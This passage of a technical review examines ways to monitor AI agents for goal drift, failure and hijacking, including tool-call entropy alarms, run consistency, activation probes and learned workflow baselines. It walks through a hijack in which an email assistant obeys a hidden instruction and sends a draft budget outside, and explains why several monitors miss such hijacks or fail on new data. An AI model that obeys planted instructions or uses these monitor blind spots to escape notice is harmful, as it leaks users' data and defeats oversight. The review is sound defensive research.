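Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, treat high entropy as a sign of "meltdown", their term for a change from coherent progress to behaviour such as looping, contradicting earlier observations or inventing tool outputs. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for 23,392 runs in total. The agents had seven main tools. They raise an alarm when the entropy of the tools used in the latest five calls exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

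Five calls can have only seven different entropies, which makes it possible to work out exactly what this threshold detects.

| How five calls divide among tools | Entropy | Above 1.711 bits? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 bits | no |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 bits | no |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 bits | no |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 bits | no |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 bits | no |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 bits | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 bits | yes |

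Only an agent that uses at least four different tools in five calls exceeds the threshold. An agent could do this while sensibly fixing a bug, by listing a directory, reading a file, searching the web, editing the file and running a command. An agent stuck on one tool would never exceed the threshold, although the definition of meltdown includes looping.

On the longest tasks, which would take a person at least two hours, the alarm went off most often for two of the best models.

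| Model | Runs with an alarm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 19% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 13% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 8.1% |

Khanal and colleagues explain this by saying that strong models attempt complicated strategies that sometimes break down, while weak models follow shallow routines that keep entropy low and never finish the task. But their examples of breakdown include repeated calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments, which would lower tool entropy. A simpler explanation is that competent work on long tasks often needs several tools in quick succession.

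Comparing models cannot show whether the flagged runs were the ones that failed. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 had alarms in 19% of runs and failed in about 20%, so the flagged and failed runs could overlap almost completely or not at all. But on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, it had alarms in 10% of runs and failed in only about 7%, so at least a quarter of the flagged runs must have succeeded.

Khanal and colleagues suggest responding to the alarm by saving the run's progress and continuing with a fresh context, rather than abandoning the run. They leave testing this to later work.

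### Disagreement between repeated runs

Diversity can also mean how much an agent's behaviour varies when it repeats the same task. Mehta tested this with 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages. The agent could search for document titles, retrieve a document or finish with an answer. Four models each attempted every question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. Mehta counted a question as consistent for a model if the ten runs followed at most two different action sequences, and as inconsistent if they followed four or more.

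| Model | Accuracy when consistent | Accuracy when inconsistent | Best predictor of a wrong answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | number of action sequences | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | entropy of answers | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | entropy of answers | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | entropy of answers | 0.62 |

AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Here a bad case is a question on which most of a model's runs gave the wrong answer.

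For three of the four models, the best predictor was disagreement between final answers, which is not a measure of actions. The figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best measure for each model. Even so, disagreement between runs was more informative than the model's stated confidence. In a comparison of three models on 100 questions, behavioural agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55.

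The method gives little early warning. Agreement between runs on the second action predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. The method also requires running the same task several times, which is practical for a quiz question but less so for an agent that sends emails or makes payments.

Much of the association comes from question difficulty, since a hard question can make an agent both vary its searches and get the answer wrong. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from how often the four models answered it correctly. Among the 132 easy questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent cases shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. Across all questions, with difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5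 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. Claude was consistent and right so often that there was little variation to explain.

### Hard tasks or bad runs

Task difficulty can also inflate a monitor's score when researchers evaluate it on many tasks at once. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 across the two tasks. Of the 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run, it ranks 81 correctly because they match a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one. It ranks one pair incorrectly,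 and the other 18 are ties that count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100. Within either task, however, the AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same score.

In two large collections of real coding runs, more than 99.93% of the run pairs used to calculate the usual AUROC contain runs of different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC using only pairs of runs by the same model on the same task. Their predictors used features such as run length, error messages, repetition and tool diversity. The following results come from about 80,000 runs of a coding agent with three Llama 3 models.

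| What the predictor has seen | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the task's failure rate | 0.95 | 0.50 |

For another 67,074 runs with the stronger model Qwen3-Coder-480B, AUROC within a task stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns. The group also rebuilt the failure predictor of Cho and colleagues. The rebuilt version had an AUROC of about 0.81 over all complete runs, matching the published result, but only 0.51 within a task after one turn.

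The features were tested together, so these results do not isolate the effect of tool diversity. They do show that a monitor can have a high AUROC without being able to detect when a run is going wrong. An operator might still use predicted difficulty to decide which tasks to give an agent, but stopping a bad run requires distinguishing it from good runs of the same task. In simulations based on one set of coding runs, early stopping gave a net benefit only once AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

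Failures were also harder to predict in stronger models. Across 17 models in a different collection, AUROC within a task was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues present this as an association, since the models differ in more than capability. If the association holds generally, a monitor validated on a weak model may fail when the operator switches to a stronger one.

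Mehta's consistency score has a related limit. All ten attempts at a question share one score, so the score can't be used to identify which attempts went wrong.

### When an agent is consistently wrong

For 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's questions, depending on the model, the agent was consistent, following at most two paths, but its majority answer was wrong. On the 36 hardest questions, consistent agents were usually wrong. Agents were consistent in 61 combinations of a model and a hard question, and Mehta's scoring marked 52 of these wrong. About 30% of the 52 were scoring errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul", so roughly 36 of the 61 were really wrong.

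These cases matter most for detecting goal drift because an agent set on a wrong goal may act just as consistently, as in Menon and colleagues' tests with a rewritten goal. An alarm triggered by inconsistent behaviour would miss such an agent. The comparison is only an analogy, since the agents in Mehta's experiment had the right goal and reached the wrong answer, but it shows that consistent behaviour is poor evidence that an agent is doing what it should.

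Consistently wrong cases made up 61% of errors for Claude, the more consistent model, and 25% for Llama. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Mehta attributes this to early mistakes that commit an agent to a wrong course, so that repeating the run repeats the error. Variation sometimes helped. In 27 of the 69 combinations in which a model was inconsistent on a hard question, at least one run found the right answer.

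Measuring a model's internal activations does not remove the ambiguity. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and compared its activations at the fourth step across runs. More similar activations went with less variation in run length (a correlation of −0.35), largely because runs that retrieved the same documents had similar activations and also behaved alike.

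Similarity did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 on 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 on 21 questions where it gave the same wrong answer in most runs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Run lengths varied more on the 21 questions, so runs that agree on a wrong answer do not always reach it in a consistent way.

Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent more consistent by telling it, at the third step, to commit to a reasoning strategy. This cut the variation in run length by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length, but accuracy hardly changed, from 90.2% to 90.8%. The reduction in variation was not significant compared with an agent that received no extra text.

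Normal diversity can be misleading too, because a model's behaviour can stay varied without responding to its situation. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues) studied the reasoning that models produce while they train as agents. It found that entropy could stay stable while a model fell back on fixed templates that looked varied but did not depend on the question.

### Probes that read activations

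A probe is a simple classifier that makes a prediction from a model's internal activations. *Goal-Drift Probes*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that probes predicted failure far better than a baseline built from the agent's behaviour. The agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to do chores in ALFWorld. The probes predicted failure three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on two freshly collected sets of runs, and 0.97 to 0.98 with a Llama model.

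Despite the paper's title, the outcome it predicts is failure to complete the task. The paper attributes these failures to agents losing track of their objective, but it would give the same label to an agent that adopted a new goal and one that never found the soap. *SkillDAG*'s count suggests that the second kind may be more common. Its agent ran a different model in the same simulation. Most of its 46 failures were loops, and 38 of the 46 used up all 30 steps allowed.

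*Goal-Drift Probes* found that the activation directions that predicted different kinds of failure were similar, with cosines of at least 0.79 (1 would mean identical), and interprets them as a single "about-to-fail" axis. An alarm based on that axis might go off for real goal drift, but it probably could not distinguish drift from the agent being stuck. A separate probe in the same paper is more relevant to goal drift because it identifies which task the agent is doing, with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. If its output changed mid-run, this could be evidence that the agent had switched tasks.

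Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got much weaker results from probes on two larger models doing coding tasks. When they compared runs of the same task, the probes' average AUROC was 0.51 for both models. Three simple measures of run length beat the best probe when the group compared runs across tasks, but their AUROC was only 0.50 within a task.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two papers. The coding probes used at most the first ten turns, which may be long before anything goes wrong, and they had to distinguish between attempts at the same task. The ALFWorld probes predicted failure three steps ahead in a small model. They also worked on types of chore absent from training, and their performance largely held up after correcting for step number, so they did more than memorise tasks or count steps. But some chores are harder than others, so a probe could still score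 well in comparisons between different chores by recognising the harder ones.

### Why one threshold does not work

The same problem can lower or raise the diversity of an agent's actions. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools and sorted the failed runs by what the agents did after the first error. In 48.6% of failures, the agent kept calling tools intensively without recovering, and in 26.7% it stopped early or returned an invalid answer. An agent that gives up after two calls has at most 1 bit of entropy. One that persists may have near-zero entropy if it retries the same tool, or high entropy if it tries every available tool. The models also differed, with GPT-4o often persisting without success and Kimi-K2.6 more often using too few tools.

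Settings unrelated to the goal also affect diversity. In a small test with 20 questions and five runs per question, Mehta raised the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's choices, from 0 to 0.7. The average number of different action sequences rose from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini, from 1.0 to 1.7 for Claude and from 2.3 to 3.3 for Llama. Accuracy did not change for any of the three models.

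An alarm for low entropy would flag an agent that keeps searching for the same server, but also one that is reading a folder of files. Aegis' *Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories* reports that customer-service agents also often narrow their range of tools during a run. An alarm for high entropy would flag an agent that tries tools at random, but in tests by Khanal and colleagues it mostly flagged two of the most successful models and did not flag the weakest, which failed over 90% of the longest tasks. Using both alarms would flag more failures but also more good work, and neither would detect an agent that pursues the wrong goal with an ordinary mix of tools.

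## Detecting hijacked agents from their tool calls

Hijacking should be the easiest change of goal to detect from an agent's tool calls. Goal drift can build up gradually, but a hijack starts at one identifiable step, and the calls before that step are unaffected. The attacker also usually wants something that the user's task does not require, such as a payment to a new account, so the agent may need to use an extra tool or a new destination.

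The simulated hijacks in Pinjari and Saint-Germain's benchmark mostly follow this pattern. The ten tools whose outputs most often carried planted instructions all read information, while the ten that hijacked agents used most all changed something or sent it elsewhere. When the language model that wrote the benchmark invented full hijacks of a banking agent, it kept making the agent send emails with two tools that did not exist. An automatic check rejected 2,160 attempts, 1,956 of them for this reason.

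### One extra email

Suppose the email assistant obeys the hidden instruction in message 104, sends the draft budget to an outside address, and then finishes arranging the budget meeting.

| Step | Tool name | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | search_email, then read_email three times | as before |
| 5 | read_email | message 104, with the hidden instruction |
| 6 | send_email | to an outside address: draft budget |
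| 7 | create_event | "Budget meeting", Thursday 15:00 |
| 8 | send_email | to Dana: "Confirmed, Thursday 15:00" |
| 9 | send_email | to Omar: "Confirmed, Thursday 15:00" |

The run now has nine calls: four reads, three sends, one search and one calendar entry. Its tool entropy is

H = (4/9) log₂(9/4) + (3/9) log₂ 3 + 2 × (1/9) log₂ 9 = 1.753 bits

Without the hijack, the entropy of the assistant's tool calls was 1.750 bits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs is 0.006 bits, far less than chance typically produces in runs this short. Reading one more harmless message would have lowered the entropy to 1.66 bits, a change about 30 times as large as the one the hijack caused. If a third person had been coming to the meeting, the assistant would have sent three confirmations, and its tool-call counts would have matched those of the hijacked run exactly.

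A different attack could change the entropy more. If the instruction had been to delete a message, the run would have used a fifth tool and its entropy would have been 2.06 bits. But a single call to any other new tool, such as one that looks up a phone number, would have had the same effect.

The hijacked run stands out more clearly in two other ways: the assistant has never written to the outside address before, and it sends an email before it creates the calendar entry. If the assistant always creates the entry first when it arranges meetings, a profile of call order would give this run a low probability. Checking the recipient requires a log that includes each call's arguments. Checking the order requires a baseline of similar tasks, because an assistant that also answers questions will often send an email straight after reading one.

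Harmless work can have both features too. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks in which an agent retrieves a planted memory and then sends an email. A detector that looked for this order also flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs in an experiment with 13 models, because agents often look something up before they write. A check on recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to external business contacts. The two checks combined still flagged 45%.

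### Which clues carry over to other data

In Pinjari and Saint-Germain's benchmark, 53.7% of attacked runs and 10.0% of benign runs had a recipient outside the user's contacts and their organisations. But about a third of attacked runs had neither an outside recipient nor an outside web address.

The same researchers trained a simple classifier on six features, including outside recipients, suspicious words and the number of calls to tools that send, delete or execute something. An outside recipient had the largest weight (0.60) and the number of these calls the smallest (0.07), so where the agent sent things mattered more than how often it made these calls. The classifier caught 88.0% of full hijacks, but only 23.1% of delayed ones and 8.2% of partial ones. The email assistant's hijack is partial because the assistant returns to the user's task after one bad step.

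Detectors that use more of the log score much higher on this benchmark. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a neural network on the text of every step and on features that mark unfamiliar recipients. The network caught 98.6% of partial hijacks and 93.2% of delayed ones, and flagged only 2.9% of harmless runs that contained suspicious-looking content.

Abbasi and colleagues tested whether such results carry over to other data. They trained several detectors on Pinjari and Saint-Germain's synthetic runs, then applied them to runs they had recorded of five commercial models on the AgentDojo benchmark. They also tested the language-model monitor AlignmentCheck, without training it on either benchmark.

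| What the detector uses | AUROC on the synthetic runs | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural features, including tool diversity | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| The same features plus tool counts | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| The same features plus the order of calls | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| The full text of every step | 0.999 | 0.52 |
| AlignmentCheck: the request and the actions | 0.86 | 0.93 |

All the trained detectors fell to about chance. The full-text detector had largely learned how the synthetic data were written. For example, "2026" appeared in 74.2% of the benign training runs but 4.6% of the attacked ones. A rebuilt version of DriftNet fell from 0.998 to 0.48, so the original's excellent scores may partly reflect the same artefacts. The most influential behavioural feature was the average length of tool responses rather than tool diversity, and that length was probably another artefact.

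The hijacks in AgentDojo were still detectable, but the clues differed from those in the other benchmark. The same kinds of detector, trained on AgentDojo itself, had AUROCs ranging from 0.74 for the behavioural features to 0.996 for the full text. AlignmentCheck may have done better because it compares actions with the user's goal, but its developers had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, so its score there could be optimistic.

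*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) found a similar weakness in detectors that use little beyond tool names. A detector using tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments had an AUROC of 0.90 when the training and test runs shared tasks, but only 0.64 on new tasks. It had apparently learned which tools each task normally uses. A detector that read the arguments and responses scored 0.89 on new tasks. Most attacks in this dataset altered those arguments and responses directly, which can leave the pattern of calls unchanged. The higher score may also partly reflect differences between models, since the benign runs came from eight models and the attacks all targeted one.

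An attacker who knows the baseline may keep close to it, so detection results for attackers who don't know it are an upper bound. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found only one that tested attackers who adapt.

### Learning a normal workflow

*TraceAegis* (October 2025) describes a system that learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls and the circumstances in which each sequence makes sense. The system needs the tools' inputs and outputs but not the agent's prompts or reasoning.

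One of its test cases is a clinic agent that matches a patient's symptoms to medical departments and fetches a checklist from each. The system builds its baseline in three steps.

1. It arranges the tools in levels according to their positions in past normal runs. The tools that interpret symptoms come first, and the departments share a lower level because the agent may contact them in any order.
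2. It uses the levels to split each run into short sequences. A run that interprets symptoms and then contacts orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two sequences, one ending at each department.
3. A language model writes a rule for each sequence, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges rules for the same sequence. If arm pain also led to orthopaedics in past runs, the merged rule covers both.

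The system splits every new run into short sequences in the same way and flags the run if any sequence is unfamiliar. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the details fit the rules. Referring a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department would fail this second check even if the sequence of tools were familiar.

The benchmark covers the clinic agent and an agent that submits purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half the abnormal runs have unfamiliar sequences, and the other half have familiar sequences with the wrong content. The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy, but not false-positive rates. The false-positive rates below assume a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent, which fits the reported figures.

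| Language model used for the rules | Clinic: recall | Clinic: false positives | Purchasing: recall | Purchasing: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% | 9% | 93% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

Results depended heavily on the language model, especially for false positives. In the purchasing task, the system caught all 150 runs with unfamiliar sequences, regardless of the model. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 runs with familiar sequences but wrong content. The rules helped considerably with these runs, as GPT-OSS-120B caught only 13 on its own and 130 as part of the system.

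Without splitting runs into short sequences, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B. The rules became muddled because each one mixed conditions for several departments.

This system can flag a run even when no attacker has changed the agent's goal. In some abnormal clinic runs, a faulty tool recommended psychiatry for back pain and the agent followed the recommendation while still trying to help the patient. In others, users asked the agent to do something outside its job, such as search for sensitive files. Both test agents follow fairly fixed workflows, and an assistant with more varied work would probably produce more harmless sequences that the system had never seen.

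The researchers also tried the system at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's own testers planted the attacks. The system identified 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses, including one that told the agent to call a particular tool for a "security check" that would capture sensitive user information. It also caught 132 of 140 deliberately altered call sequences, or 94.3%. The paper doesn't report the total number of planted instructions or the number of false alarms in this trial, so readers can't calculate what share of the planted instructions the system caught or estimate how often it would interrupt normal work.

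In one attack, a payload hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the code to verify its findings. The attack only swapped the last two of the normal workflow's five stages, and a swap like this leaves tool entropy unchanged.

### Comparing a response with its clean copy

A hijack enters through a tool response, so a monitor could also examine how each response affects the agent's next choice. Xu and colleagues studied this effect in August 2026, using faulty responses instead of attacks. They calculated policy entropy from the probabilities that the model Qwen3-8B assigned to a customer-service agent's 17 possible actions.

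The researchers replayed 53 tasks up to the point where the agent looks up an order. They then gave the model either the true response or an altered copy, with everything before it identical. The effect of the alteration is

ΔH = H(after the altered response) − H(after the true response)

The value is negative if the model has concentrated its probability on fewer actions and positive if it has spread its probability over more. Each comparison uses the same task at the same step, so differences between tasks cancel out.

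The model often put nearly all its probability on one next action, so the table covers only tasks where the entropy over next actions was at least 0.01 nats after the true response.

| Altered response | Tasks | Entropy fell below 0.01 nats | Favoured action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error message | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| A false order status | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| A payment method that is not the customer's | 16 | 2 | 0 |

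Bad input could also spread the distribution. In two tasks not included in this table, a false order status raised the entropy from below 0.01 to above 0.5 nats.

An agent's actions may become more concentrated because it is confidently retrying a failed look-up or because it has confidently accepted false information. The direction of the change in entropy therefore does not show whether the agent is responding well, so Xu and colleagues also consider which action the agent favours. With later steps included, error messages changed the favoured action 28 times, and 16 of those changes were to reading the information again. A false order status changed it 15 times, never to a tool for checking information and nine times to an action that would modify the customer's records.

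An operator will seldom have such a clean copy, because the log contains only the response that arrived, which a fault or an attack may have changed. An operator who had the true response could compare the two texts directly. Other tasks are a poor substitute, because the model's choices differed greatly between tasks even after true responses. It gave over 99% of the probability to reading information again in 35 of the 53 tasks, and less than 1% in 14.

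The effect on entropy was also brief. By the next step, the median difference was close to zero for all three alterations, so a monitor that checked only occasionally could miss the effect. The experiment used one model in one type of shop task, and the faults came from templates. An attacker's instructions might affect the distribution differently.

### Rules for suspicious sequences

Another option is to define dangerous sequences in advance, which removes the need for a baseline. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, July 2026) proposes a system that would sit between an agent and its tools and assign each call to one of six attack stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other systems) and exfiltration (sending data out). A statistical model would infer the stage from 20 features, such as the type of action, the sensitivity of the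 arguments and the time between calls.

Five rules would then check the last ten calls for suspicious progressions. For example, one would block a call that sends out sensitive data the agent has just read, and another would warn when the agent jumps ahead two or more stages.

The researchers traced the design by hand through five attack scenarios from earlier security research, using illustrative values for the features. They did not run the system, estimate the probabilities in its statistical model or measure any error rates. In one scenario, the trace ends in a critical alert, although the only rule it triggers should issue a warning.

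The scenarios also contain no harmless runs for comparison. In the bank-fraud scenario, an agent checks a balance, lists the payees, adds a new one and transfers money. A customer paying a new builder could need the same four calls. Narayan and colleagues expect that the rule for sensitive data moving across several servers could raise false alarms in legitimate business workflows. They plan to calibrate the design on real logs.

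## How much ordinary behaviour varies between tasks, runs and versions

The third premise requires that a change in an agent's actions stand out from ordinary variation. An agent's actions ordinarily vary between tasks, runs and model versions. They also vary when requests become vaguer, when the agent gets new tools, and when it moves from looking up information to acting on it.

### Customer-service runs that narrow

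Aegis, an open-source project, applied an entropy alarm to logs from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The alarm flags a run as a "collapse" if the entropy of the tool names is at least 0.3 nats lower in its last four calls than in its first four. Of 1,960 runs by two models from 2024, 812 had the required eight calls, and the alarm flagged 39.8% of those 812.

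These were ordinary benchmark runs, and Aegis does not claim that narrowing makes an agent fail. Narrowing suits customer-service work, because an agent that has found the customer and the order needs only a few tools to finish. One flagged run began by finding a customer, reading the customer's details and looking up order details twice. It ended with three more order look-ups and an exchange. Aegis describes this as the usual pattern of a retail run.

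The share of runs flagged depended on both the model and the task.

| Model | Retail tasks | Airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.2% of 421 runs | 31.6% of 152 runs |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% of 178 runs | 36.1% of 61 runs |

On retail tasks, Claude narrowed its range of actions far more often, but on airline tasks the difference between the models was small enough to be chance. The average fall in diversity also rose with run length, from about zero in runs of eight calls to about 0.6 nats in runs of 26 or more. Aegis does not compare the models on runs of equal length, so length may explain part of the difference between them on retail tasks.

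The method also has a problem of its own. Four calls can have only five different entropies.

| How four calls divide among tools | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 nats |
| 3, 1 | 0.56 nats |
| 2, 2 | 0.69 nats |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 nats |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 nats |

The smallest possible fall is 0.13 nats and the next smallest is 0.35. An agent can therefore cross the 0.3 threshold by repeating one more call, so that it uses three different tools at the end of a run instead of four. About 70% of the flagged runs fell by either 0.35 or 0.48 nats, the two smallest amounts that trigger the alarm.

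Aegis found many runs in which diversity barely fell, a second peak at a fall of around 0.4, and almost nothing in between. The two peaks probably come from the window size, not from agents that "either stay open or fall off a cliff", as the paper concluded. No run could have recorded a fall between 0.13 and 0.35, however gradually the agent narrowed its choices.

Chance alone would also trigger this alarm often. If an agent picked every call uniformly at random from eight tools, its entropy would fall enough to trigger the alarm in 29% of runs, or 28% with four tools. GPT-4o triggered it no more often than that on retail tasks. The comparison is rough, since real agents do not choose tools at random. Chance cannot explain the narrowing in long runs, because random rises and falls in entropy would average out to zero.

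The alarm can also miss large changes. Aegis presents one run as stable because its entropy was 1.04 nats at the start and at the end. The run began with one call to find the customer, one to read the customer's details and two to look up orders. It ended with a product look-up, an exchange and two calls to a "think" tool. No tool appears in both sets of calls, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is 1 bit, the highest possible value.

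### Repeating the same task

Repeating one task removes the differences between tasks and phases. Yagubyan found an average similarity of 0.87 in the order of tool calls. The measure divides the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracts the result from 1. For example, "search, read, send" and "search, send" differ by one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

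Llama 3.3 70B was less steady than the other five models. It scored 0.71 and followed an average of 3.3 different sequences per task, while the others scored between 0.87 and 0.92. Yagubyan's simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Live tools add more variation, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors and delays among the causes.

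When two of Yagubyan's runs differed, they first did so at the first or second call 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore suggests a low-overhead monitor that compares the first two calls with a reference sequence for that type of task. But the tasks averaged only two or three calls, so the first two calls were most of the run. The check would also happen too early to catch goal drift, and it would miss most hijacks unless the agent read the attacker's text almost immediately.

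Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and compared repeated runs token by token. The runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. A model's choices should not be random at temperature 0, but the runs still diverged because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small differences.

In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were asked to change how the web framework Django handles pages of results. Their outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Both runs first called the same shell tool, so a log of tool names would not show this difference. Bjarnason and colleagues measured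 tokens rather than actions, so their result does not establish how soon tool choices usually diverge.

The amount of variation also differs from step to step within a run. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) restarted coding agents several times from the same point in a run. The next action varied at some points and was effectively fixed at others.

*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for hiding an identifying code in an agent's choices, which requires the agent to state a probability for each available action before every step. The paper reports the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these probabilities across independent runs of the same task. These figures can serve as a noise floor, the amount of divergence that must be exceeded for an alarm to be informative.

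| Tasks | Model | First step | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench (calls to online services) | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| ALFWorld (simulated chores) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Both runs have the same history at the first step. Once they make different choices, they face different situations, and the divergence grows. An alarm set at 0.3 for the household agent would go off for an average pair of normal runs, even though 0.3 is far above the floor at the first step. The two rows come from different models, so the tasks alone may not explain the gap between 0.18 and 0.46.

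These figures describe stated probabilities at single steps. Tool shares counted over dozens of calls would probably vary less, because some of the variation averages out. An operator who monitors tool shares would have to measure their ordinary variation separately.

### Changes in the request, the tools and the model

Four of Yagubyan's 19 tasks were deliberately vague, such as "What should I focus on this week?" On these, tool-order similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89 on the clearer tasks, and argument similarity was 0.52, compared with 0.72. Llama's tool-order similarity fell to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but the direction is plausible because a vague request leaves the agent to decide what to do. A new user who writes vague requests could therefore make an agent look erratic without changing how it pursues its goals.

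The kind of task affects diversity too. In Huang and colleagues' data, the average entropy of DeepSeek-Chat's stated probabilities ranged from 1.38 bits on one group of ToolBench tasks to 2.93 bits on chores that involve heating an object. These averages cover only the steps at which the model's choice could carry part of the hidden code.

Even the wording of a tool's output can affect what an agent does. The same researchers rewrote what the household agent read at each step without adding or removing any facts, and the agent then chose the same action in only 49% of 2,326 steps. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, because the model's choices also vary when the text is unchanged. Still, a supplier that rephrases its status messages could change the actions logged for every agent that reads them.

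A new tool can change the log more than an attack does. Suppose the email assistant gets a tool that finds a time when everyone is free. To arrange the budget meeting, it now makes one search, one call to the new tool, one calendar entry and two sends, and no longer reads any messages. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between these five calls and the original eight is 0.38 bits, about 60 times the divergence caused by the hijack of the same assistant.

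Badertdinov and Golubev measured the effects of changing the model or its settings. All their agents worked on the same 110 coding tasks, and the scaffolding stayed fixed within each comparison.

| Change | Actions per run before | Actions per run after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 42.8 | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to 5 | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5.5, medium to extra-high reasoning effort | 24.2 | 43.4 |
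| Claude Opus 4.8, low to extra-high reasoning effort | 31.3 | 54.4 |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. At higher effort, Claude Opus 4.8 explored more and checked its work more often. The share of runs in which it inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. A shift like this could easily trigger a goal-drift alarm, although the operator had only changed a setting.

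When a model is updated or its scaffolding changes, the mix of action types an agent uses changes less than the mix of specific commands. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, file reads fell only from 32.3% to 28.4% of all actions, while the share of file reads that used a particular shell command for printing selected lines rose from 6.9% to 58.8%.

Badertdinov and Golubev also tested whether an agent's habits identify it. They summarised each of 111 combinations of model, scaffolding and settings by eight features, including normalised entropy. Using only these features, they matched a combination's runs on one half of the code repositories to its runs on the other half 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. Differences in the tasks that each combination received may have made the matching easier, but the result suggests that a baseline from one combination may not fit another.

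An operator who rents a model may not know when that combination changes. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) used the same hosted model names throughout, but note that the provider can change the version behind a name at any time.

### Baselines that fit the work

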